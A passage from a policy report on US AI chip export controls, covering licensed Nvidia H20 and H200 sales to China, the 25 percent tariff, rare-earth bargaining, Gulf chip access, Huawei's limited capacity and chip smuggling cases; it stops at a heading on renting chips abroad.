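Other explanations fit much of what happened. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip limit as G42 on the same day in November 2025, so the stake in World Liberty was evidently not a condition for a license. The UAE's support in the war could explain why it alone moved to A:5 the following July. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain because BIS promised favorable treatment to one named company and gave no reason, although MGX's large investments in American AI may have been reason enough.

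The suspicion that the UAE bought its access could make that access less secure. Leber and his co-authors warn that the upgrade may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. A new administration would find it easier to withdraw the favor if many Americans thought the UAE had bought it.

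## How has Washington used chip sales in its dealings with China?

Since April 2025, Washington has blocked, reopened and then expanded sales of American AI chips to China, and it has twice asked for a share of the money. It has used the chips as a concession in trade talks, and officials have defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Sales have stayed small, mainly because Beijing has kept out most of the chips Washington approved. In November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them.

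### The H20, blocked and reopened

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules barred the stronger chips it had been selling there. The H20 has a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for the lower tier of controls. Its memory was nearly as fast as that of Nvidia's best chips at the time, and the rules did not limit memory.

In April 2025 the government closed that gap by telling Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. The government told Nvidia privately, without publishing a rule, so the best public record is in the company's securities filings. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing one of these filings, reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that exceeded demand.

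The policy lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. The arrangement had a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. Nvidia told investors in August that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

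The payment would have been small in any case. By November 2025 Nvidia had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s under the new licenses, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent cut, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. BIS implemented the policy in January 2026, but its rule does not mention a payment. The money comes from a tariff that Trump proclaimed the day before the rule took effect. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the two measures use the same performance thresholds.

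TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A chip sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai faces a presumption of denial. The bureau's rule also requires laboratory tests in the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent import duty. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses, but none of these exemptions covers chips bound for China. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund an importer can often claim after re-exporting goods.

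The government probably chose an import duty because it is not formally a tax on exports. A critic could still call it an export tax in substance, since it falls mainly on goods that are about to leave the country. The official justification is that the United States depends too heavily on imported chips, but that has little to do with chips that enter the country only for testing.

The BIS rule's limit on sharing model weights could trouble Chinese buyers more than the duty. A cloud company that receives the chips must not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s.

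### What Washington conceded

The table compares the two chips Washington has been willing to let China buy with two it still bars and with Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, and for the Huawei chip are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Status for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | License required since April 2025 |
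| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB per second | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB per second | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second | Made in China |

When Washington moved from the H20 to the H200 in its chip sales to China, it mainly conceded the ability to train models. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast. Training consists mostly of arithmetic, so it could take almost seven times as long on the H20. Writing an answer for a single user depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every few letters of text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and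 an H200 about 69 times, so the two chips are nearly equal at this task. Serving many users at once needs more arithmetic and favors the H200.

Washington still withheld much more powerful chips from China. A GB300 has 3.8 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, although the ratio falls to about 2.5 for work at 8 or 16 bits, the precisions developers have used for most of their training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second, just above AMD's MI325X and well below any of Nvidia's current flagship chips.

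### What reached China

Washington approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that deliveries stayed negligible that month even as more buyers received licenses, so licensing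 was not what held up the trade.

The sales lacked China's permission. In August Beijing let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses it grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

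The figure of 600,000 stored chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, they would be worth $12 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the three months to October 25, and Kessler's testimony suggests that very few had left before then. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned many of the stored chips, or had booked the sales elsewhere. The sources may also have overstated the number. The claim that most of the approved chips did not get into China is more reliable, since Kessler's testimony, Nvidia's forecasts and Reuters' sources all support it.

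On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

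Nvidia can afford the loss, since the licensed sales to China made up only a little over 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centers that quarter. The US Treasury's 25 percent share of those $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. That is far more than the H20 could have raised, but a small sum for a government to weigh against national security.

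### Would sales keep China dependent?

Officials have given a strategic reason for the sales as well as a financial one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

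The argument rests on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through the company's CUDA platform, and over the years they build up code, tools and habits that are hard to transfer to a Huawei chip. As long as they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to switch, so Huawei loses revenue and customers who would find faults in its chips and help fix them. A ban sends that revenue and those customers to Huawei. Jacob Bourne, an analyst quoted by Daily Sabah, said in August 2025 that American restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China".

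Opponents of the sales reply that China already has engineers, electricity and data but lacks computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. On this view, each H200 directly helps a rival's AI industry, and possibly its armed forces, whatever software it runs.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or manufacturing capacity. If Huawei could make more chips but can't sell them, an imported H200 takes a sale from Huawei and adds little to China's total computing power. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the H200's full computing power is added to China's total.

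The evidence mostly points to a shortage of capacity. Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and American rules also restrict their supply of high-bandwidth memory. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. At a TPP of roughly 12,500 each, those would come to

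600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion TPP

while the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong come to

600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

So the stored chips could provide more computing power than a year's planned output of Huawei's main product. The comparison is rough because production may differ from the plan, the estimates are more than a year old, and Huawei has newer chips and several Chinese competitors. Even if Chinese output were double the plan, 600,000 H200s would still be a very large addition.

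Prices suggest the same thing. A source told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or over $100,000 per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are illegal to send to China, went for more than 20 million yuan. Buyers with a good domestic alternative would not pay this much, so the headline on James's article, which describes homemade chips cornering the Chinese market, is hard to take literally. Domestic chips may have most of the sales that Beijing allows, but that is partly because Beijing keeps the competition out.

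The same prices also support the dependence argument somewhat, because they show how much Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that meets the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is more than fourteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed data-center chips in the quarter to October. The companies already have the attachment to Nvidia that Lutnick wanted to create, but the argument left out their government's ability to overrule them.

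### Rare earths and the trade talks

Beijing has leverage of its own because China refines around nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and wind turbines. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, factories outside China were running short, and Ford stopped an SUV plant in Chicago for a week.

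Washington imposed the license requirement on the H20 five days after China's announcement. When it lifted the block in July, after talks in Geneva and London, Lutnick said the H20 had been part of the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. The two governments did not publish an agreement trading H20 sales for magnets, but the American officials' account of the link is fairly clear.

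The pattern repeated in the autumn. In late September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. These covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, closely copying the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year. The H200 announcement followed less than six weeks later. The timing is only suggestive, because no official has tied the H200 to rare earths as openly as Lutnick tied the H20.

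Losing access to rare earths does damage faster than losing access to chips. A car plant without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks, while a country without the newest AI chips falls behind over years and can partly compensate with older chips or more efficient software. This gives Beijing an advantage in any short confrontation. It also means American export controls, which BIS presents as security policy, now change with the state of the trade talks. Washington treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell in April but acceptable by July, with no obvious security reason for the change.

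### When the buyer refuses

Beijing mostly declined to use the concession it had obtained. At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways to track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied the chip had any. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. The proposals were meant to stop smuggling, but they gave Beijing an argument against legal sales. The Financial Times reported in August that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders and that officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

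In September China's market regulator found in a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by violating the terms of an earlier acquisition, and the internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centers. The government also supported domestic suppliers with a state chip fund of about $47 billion and, according to the Financial Times, with cheaper electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips.

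*Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by the time BIS published the H200 rule, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had conceded that China was "rejecting" the chip and outsmarting American strategy. In July 2026, however, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in all for training, and should give Chinese processors priority for running finished models. This division makes sense for Beijing. The H200's advantage over the alternatives is greatest in training, so the purchases give China some of the computing power it most lacks. Running models is the larger and steadier market, and domestic chips can serve it adequately, so Huawei keeps its customers.

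China also has good reason not to rely on American chips. Since 2022 Washington has cut off sales of Nvidia's best chips and then of two rounds of weaker ones made to comply with its rules, each time with little or no notice. Making a customer dependent works only if the customer expects supply to continue. The cutoffs led Beijing to expect more of them, and American officials added to its distrust by speaking publicly of getting China addicted to American chips.

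China can turn down older chips such as the H200, so permission to buy them gives Washington little leverage over the Chinese government, although Chinese companies still want them. Washington can withhold newer chips without Beijing's cooperation, and China can't obtain large numbers of Rubin chips by rejecting other offers. Beijing may be holding out for a better offer, though no public evidence confirms this. In the same month that Nvidia stopped shipping, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, the other main way they get access to chips. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) covers these restrictions.

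### Older chips for a fee, newer chips for an ally

*Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, says Gulf governments saw the revenue share in the H20 deal as a sign that U.S. chip policy was becoming more accommodating and transactional, even though the H20 is weaker than the chips they wanted. Policy did move in that direction, but the terms Gulf governments got were quite different from those of the H20 deal.

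China may apply to buy chips up to the level of the H200, sale by sale, and pays a 25 percent tariff to the US Treasury. G42 may buy GB300s or Rubins without a license until April 2027 and pays no such tariff on chips shipped straight from Taiwan. The UAE's side of the bargain is investment in American companies, support against Iran and G42's break with Chinese suppliers. It is easy to verify that a tariff has been collected, while outsiders can hardly tell how much of the UAE's $1.4 trillion in investment is new money. But the tariff does not change China's behavior, and it gives the US government a financial interest in approving the sales it is supposed to scrutinize.

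Washington allowed China more computing power than the age of the chips suggests. If 10 Chinese companies each had permission for 100,000 H200s, their combined allowance equaled about 264,000 GB300s by TPP, more than seven times what G42's November 2025 license allowed. Beijing, not BIS, kept most of that computing power out of China.

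## Would the Gulf buy Chinese chips if America refused?

Gulf states could not buy many Chinese AI chips today, because Huawei can't make enough even for China. The warning that an American refusal would push the Gulf toward China is therefore weak for chips, at least for now. China is a real alternative in cloud services and AI models, but selling the Gulf American chips does not by itself displace either. Gulf states already use both, often alongside American chips.

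### The substitution argument

People who favor selling chips to the Gulf often argue from what would happen otherwise:

1. Gulf states will build large AI data centers whether or not the United States supplies the chips.
2. If it refuses, China can supply them instead.
3. The supplier gains influence that lasts for years.
4. Refusal therefore costs the United States sales and influence, and the Gulf gets its computing power anyway.

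*Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes the May 2025 deals as a gamble by the administration that American companies would earn enough by competing directly with Chinese ones to outweigh the risk of technology leaking to adversaries. Soliman adds that clear American security standards would give emerging markets a reason to choose US technology over Chinese. This supports publishing the conditions of a sale as well as making it.

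### Would the Gulf build anyway?

AGSI notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia did not scale back their AI plans in 2025 while they waited for American licenses. Saudi Arabia's Humain launched an Arabic chat app that August, and the UAE released K2 Think, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, in September. But these are software products, and the data centers Humain announced at the time were going to use American chips.

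The closest thing to a test is the period after October 2023, when Washington began requiring licenses for chip exports to the Gulf. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that flagship projects stopped or fell behind schedule. Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, but Gulf policymakers preferred American technology and mostly seem to have waited for it.

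This is an imperfect test, because Washington had not banned the sales and Gulf buyers had reason to hope that lobbying or a new president would get them more chips. If the refusal were permanent, they would no longer have that reason to wait.

### What Huawei has offered

In July 2025 Huawei was trying to sell its older Ascend 910B chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in quantities in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Huawei was not ready to export the stronger 910C, so it offered remote access to a system in China that uses that chip.

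Nobody had signed a final deal with Huawei. Potential Emirati buyers, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest, but one source said talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority were advanced. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently made deals for well over a million American chips, so their response to Huawei is weak evidence of what they would do if they did not expect to get American chips.

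The offers were small compared with Humain's first American license. A 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,000 to 6,400, so 3,000 of them would match about 250 to 320 of Nvidia's GB300s, less than 1 percent of what the license allowed.

Huawei's newer chips still trail Nvidia's. According to specifications Huawei announced in 2025, its Ascend 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with 60,000 for Nvidia's GB300, and half the GB300's memory bandwidth. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run them. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also reports that training in China often relies on American chips.

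Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips, up to 15,488 in one of its cluster designs. This can produce a powerful system, but it uses up more chips, which are exactly what Huawei lacks. The first phase of Stargate UAE has room for about 100,000 GB300s. Matching their TPP would take

100,000 × 60,000 ÷ 8,000 = 750,000 Ascend 950DTs

In computing power, that is about four fifths of what Huawei reportedly planned to make of its main chip in all of 2026.

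### Did Huawei export more in 2026?

Huawei talked about foreign markets throughout 2026, but no sale of Ascend chips to a Gulf buyer had become public by early December. In June the company was still only considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). In mid-September Bloomberg wrote that it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt. A few days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its foreign plans on hold because it could not meet demand in China.

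Other signs point to the same shortage. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a tight supply of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. That is a large order for Huawei, but it would provide only about three fifths of the computing power allowed under G42's first American license.

Huawei has started selling foreigners computing time instead. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips built for foreign customers began operating in a coastal city in southern China in November 2026, and that it cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). On November 30, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei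 Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

A Gulf company could now rent Huawei's computing power without importing any chips. But the cluster cost about a seventh as much as the chips in G42's first license, and it has to serve customers from many countries. Renting also doesn't let the Gulf states do what they want most, which is to host the computers themselves and sell the capacity to others.

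### Two conclusions from the same facts

American officials disagreed about what Huawei's small offers meant. Advisor Perspectives reports that supporters of the Gulf deals wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and later ship them more chips. BIS's Jeffrey Kessler warned Congress not to "take too much comfort" in China's low output, given its global ambitions. Other officials thought Washington had time to insist on strict security conditions because Huawei could offer only a few thousand older chips.

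More than a year later, the second group looks right about the timing. Washington could have spent that year negotiating without losing the Gulf's chip orders to Huawei. This could change, since Huawei plans a new generation of chips each year from 2027 to 2029. A surplus of Ascend chips would be the sign to watch for, because Huawei can't compete in Abu Dhabi, however good its chips are, if Chinese companies buy all of them.

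The substitution argument is also about whether to sell or refuse, but Washington was usually choosing between strict and loose conditions on sales. G42 accepted strict conditions in 2024 and 2025. A buyer with no good alternative will accept demanding terms, so the argument gives little support to the license-free access of July 2026.

Supporters of selling have a good point that access to American chips helps deter Gulf companies from buying Chinese ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export rules, because Huawei relies on American technology to make them. It later dropped those words but kept a warning about penalties. A Gulf company that bought a few thousand Huawei chips would therefore risk losing a much larger supply of American chips. If Washington had already refused to sell, the company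 would have much less to lose.

### Chinese technology already in use

Gulf governments and companies have gone much further with Chinese software and services than with Chinese AI chips.

| Technology | Gulf user or location | Chinese company | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | None known | Huawei | Small offers in 2025 |
| Cloud | TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services platform | Tencent | In use in 2025 |
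| Cloud | Saudi government, Riyadh | Huawei | Helping to build a big-data platform in 2025 |
| Cloud | Dubai | Alibaba | Opened a second data center in October 2025 |
| Model | Mohamed bin Zayed University and G42 | Alibaba | Base model for K2 Think, September 2025 |
| Model | Humain | MiniMax | Base model for humain-m3, September 2026 |

Lawfare reports the TAMM and Riyadh examples. It also reports that the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. ECFR reports the Dubai data center and Saudi agreements with three Chinese companies: BOE on displays, Kyland on factory controls and Tsinghua Unigroup on semiconductors.

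K2 Think combined Chinese and American technology, which makes it hard to place the Gulf in either country's camp. Its developers started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight Alibaba model that anyone can download, and trained it further to reason. They served it to users on chips from Cerebras, an American company. The university has since built a second version on its own base model.

Humain's choice was more striking because the company had promised its American suppliers so much business. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that humain-m3 has 428 billion weights and that its developers trained it on more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of Arabic. Humain says the model had the highest average score of the leading models it tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*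 (2026) wrongly calls it the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic. An Abu Dhabi institute had released Falcon Arabic in May 2025.

It is less clear how much of the work was Saudi. TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". If MiniMax did most of the training, Humain has a good model but may need MiniMax again for the next one.

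### American chips can run Chinese models

Chinese models can run on non-Chinese chips, because developers can adapt a model to any chip with enough memory and suitable software. Stored at 8 bits per weight, humain-m3 takes up 428 gigabytes. AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two of these chips could hold the whole model. TradeArabia reports that Humain already has MI355X chips running in Saudi Arabia.

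A country can therefore depend on the United States for chips and on China for models at the same time. An official who counts Nvidia's sales as a victory for the "American technology stack" is counting only the chip layer. Developers may choose a Chinese model simply because it is the strongest one they can download and modify, so finding one on a Saudi server is not evidence that Saudi Arabia wants Huawei's chips. According to Liu, users downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 3 billion times in the six months to August 2026, more than those of Meta or Google.

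### How the Gulf states see it

Emirati and Saudi officials say they want an AI industry of their own and will work with whoever helps them build it. They don't describe this as playing two powers against each other. The UAE's AI minister has said the country wants to be the one that "provides solutions for countries that are not able to develop AI solutions internally". To do that, the UAE needs the best chips available, but it also has reason to prefer models it can modify and resell without permission.

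Gulf governments adjust their tone to the audience. When the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, Ambassador Al Otaiba said the UAE was ready to "fast track" its partnership with the United States. A state-backed Saudi AI fund has said it would divest from China if Washington asked. In late August 2026, a senior Saudi official answered a question from Chinese state media by praising a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation (Warner, 2026, *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*). Days later, Humain released its MiniMax-based model. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) treats the release as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while still pursuing large American partnerships.

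ECFR calls the goal a "neutral AI hub", where companies from rival blocs can do business. The Cairo Review's *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow* puts more weight on autonomy. It predicts that Gulf states will keep their American partnerships, because neither China nor Europe could take over the costs, but will try to depend less on those partnerships over time. G42's break with Huawei is consistent with both accounts, since a government can let its leading AI company choose a side while still working with both sides itself.

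The UAE is also hedging in Europe. In May 2025 it agreed with France on a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus, and G42 is a partner in Colosseum, a supercomputing project in Italy that operates under European law. Colosseum uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it gives the UAE another location for computing but not an alternative to American suppliers. BIS's license requirement for the Gulf did not cover France or Italy, so Emirati investors who were refused chips at home could still have put money into data centers there that use American chips. The substitution argument leaves out this option, which would probably appeal to them more than a few thousand older Huawei chips.

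### How China sees it

Beijing supports a campaign led by Huawei to export Chinese AI technology, but it also wants Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia. Huawei does not have enough chips for both goals, so it has put domestic customers first.

After Washington tried to discourage other countries from using Huawei's Ascend chips with its May 2025 guidance, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of bullying and warned that anyone who helped enforce the measure could be breaking Chinese law. In principle, a Gulf company with business in both countries could face penalties from Washington for using the chips and from Beijing for refusing them on Washington's orders.

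Chinese analysts have more to celebrate in AI models than in chips. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that Chinese companies used to sell finished products abroad, such as chatbots, that customers could change only in limited ways. With humain-m3, he argued, China was exporting technical standards and giving the Saudis a foundation they could control. He also expects open models to make AI governance more "multipolar". Global Times has an obvious interest in this account, but Chen's basic point about control is correct, because MiniMax can't take back weights that Humain has downloaded.

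### Influence through chips, clouds and models

A supplier's influence depends largely on what it can withhold and how hard it is to replace. G42 replaced its Huawei equipment, which suggests that Chinese influence through chip sales might not last. A larger installation, if Huawei could supply one, would be harder to replace because engineers would have written years of software for its chips.

The argument works best for cloud services. Chinese companies can supply them now, and a government that has built its services on Tencent's cloud can't move them quickly. American companies also need advanced chips in the country to offer competitive AI services from local data centers, so refusing those chips would help Alibaba in Dubai. Selling them makes it possible to replace Chinese providers, but someone still has to persuade customers to switch. In March 2025, according to The Cairo Review,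 an Emirati government department signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud to run public services.

Whether America sells or refuses chips makes little difference to which AI models the Gulf chooses. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) suggests that cheap, capable Chinese open models could give Gulf states AI without geopolitical entanglements, and that an American strategy centered on chips may struggle to counter them. "Without entanglements" goes too far if Humain has to return to MiniMax for each new version. But the models are free to download and run well on American hardware, so any Nvidia or AMD chip sold to the Gulf can run them. Washington would compete more directly by encouraging American developers to release open models that Gulf companies would rather build on.

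## Can China use American chips located in the Gulf?

China can use American chips located in the Gulf, most easily by renting them. For years the general export rules let an ordinary Chinese company rent any amount of computing power abroad, although a particular data center's license could forbid it from serving such a company. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for chips in any data center worldwide that supplies Chinese companies with more than a modest amount of computing power. The requirement covers the data centers of G42 and of American companies in the UAE.

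China could also get the chips themselves if someone diverted them, or steal the weights of an American model running in the Gulf. There is no public evidence that either has happened at a G42 or American data center there. Theft of the weights would be the hardest to undo because nobody can take back a copy, whereas a cloud company can cut off a tenant within minutes and a smuggled chip is outdated in a few years.

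### Diversion of the chips

Smugglers usually divert chips with paperwork that hides the real buyer. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median was 140,000. Nobody can count this trade directly, so they inferred its size from indirect evidence, such as press investigations of individual smugglers. The median is therefore only a rough guide. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, their combined computing power would equal

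140,000 × 15,832 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 37,000 GB300s

which is slightly more than G42's first license allowed.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington blocked the H20, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. The figure covers only deals the newspaper could trace, so it doesn't conflict with a larger estimate of the whole trade.

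American prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. On December 8 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them.

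The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information refers to "$7 Billion-Plus" in chip sales to China. The two figures may measure different things, but each is several times the value of G42's first license.

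The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly enforcement can move. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the sales, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. By then the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, but its statement referred to conduct "that may have occurred".

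### What is known about diversion from the UAE

The public evidence against the UAE is thin. In January 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source as saying that organized chip smuggling to China had been tracked out of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The source did not name G42 or any other Emirati company. BIS acknowledges in the Federal Register text of the July 2026 rule that "illicit procurement networks" might exploit the UAE's logistics network and favorable export status. Dubai is a major trading hub, and shipments can pass through it without going to a data center.

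Supporters of the Gulf deals have mostly argued that smuggling the chips out would be difficult and easy to detect. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that an inspector could visit a data center and count the racks.

Chips would be hard to smuggle out of a working campus. GB300s are installed in liquid-cooled racks of 72. The first phase of Stargate UAE could hold about 100,000 of them, and someone diverting even 1 percent would have to disconnect 14 racks, get them past the guards and ship them out of the country. OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate the cluster, would notice the missing capacity.

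Counting servers doesn't help much with small traders. A server with eight H200s weighs about 130 kilograms, fits in a crate and may never reach the address on its paperwork. Counting can also fail at a larger site if the inspector doesn't check the equipment closely. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case deceived auditors about the servers the auditors had come to see.

G42 also has less incentive than a smuggler to sell chips to China. The 20 million yuan that sellers in mainland China were asking for a Blackwell server comes to over $300,000 per chip if the server held eight, compared with about $29,000 for each chip in G42's first license. A trader who can disappear after one sale has a strong incentive to take that price, but G42 would risk its supply of chips, its American partners and its place on the license-free list.

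A monitored campus is therefore a poor source for smugglers. The Emirati government could still decide to send chips to China, and guards who work for an Emirati company would not stop it. But the government would have little reason to ship a GB300 to Shanghai if a customer there could pay to use it in Abu Dhabi.

### Renting chips abroad

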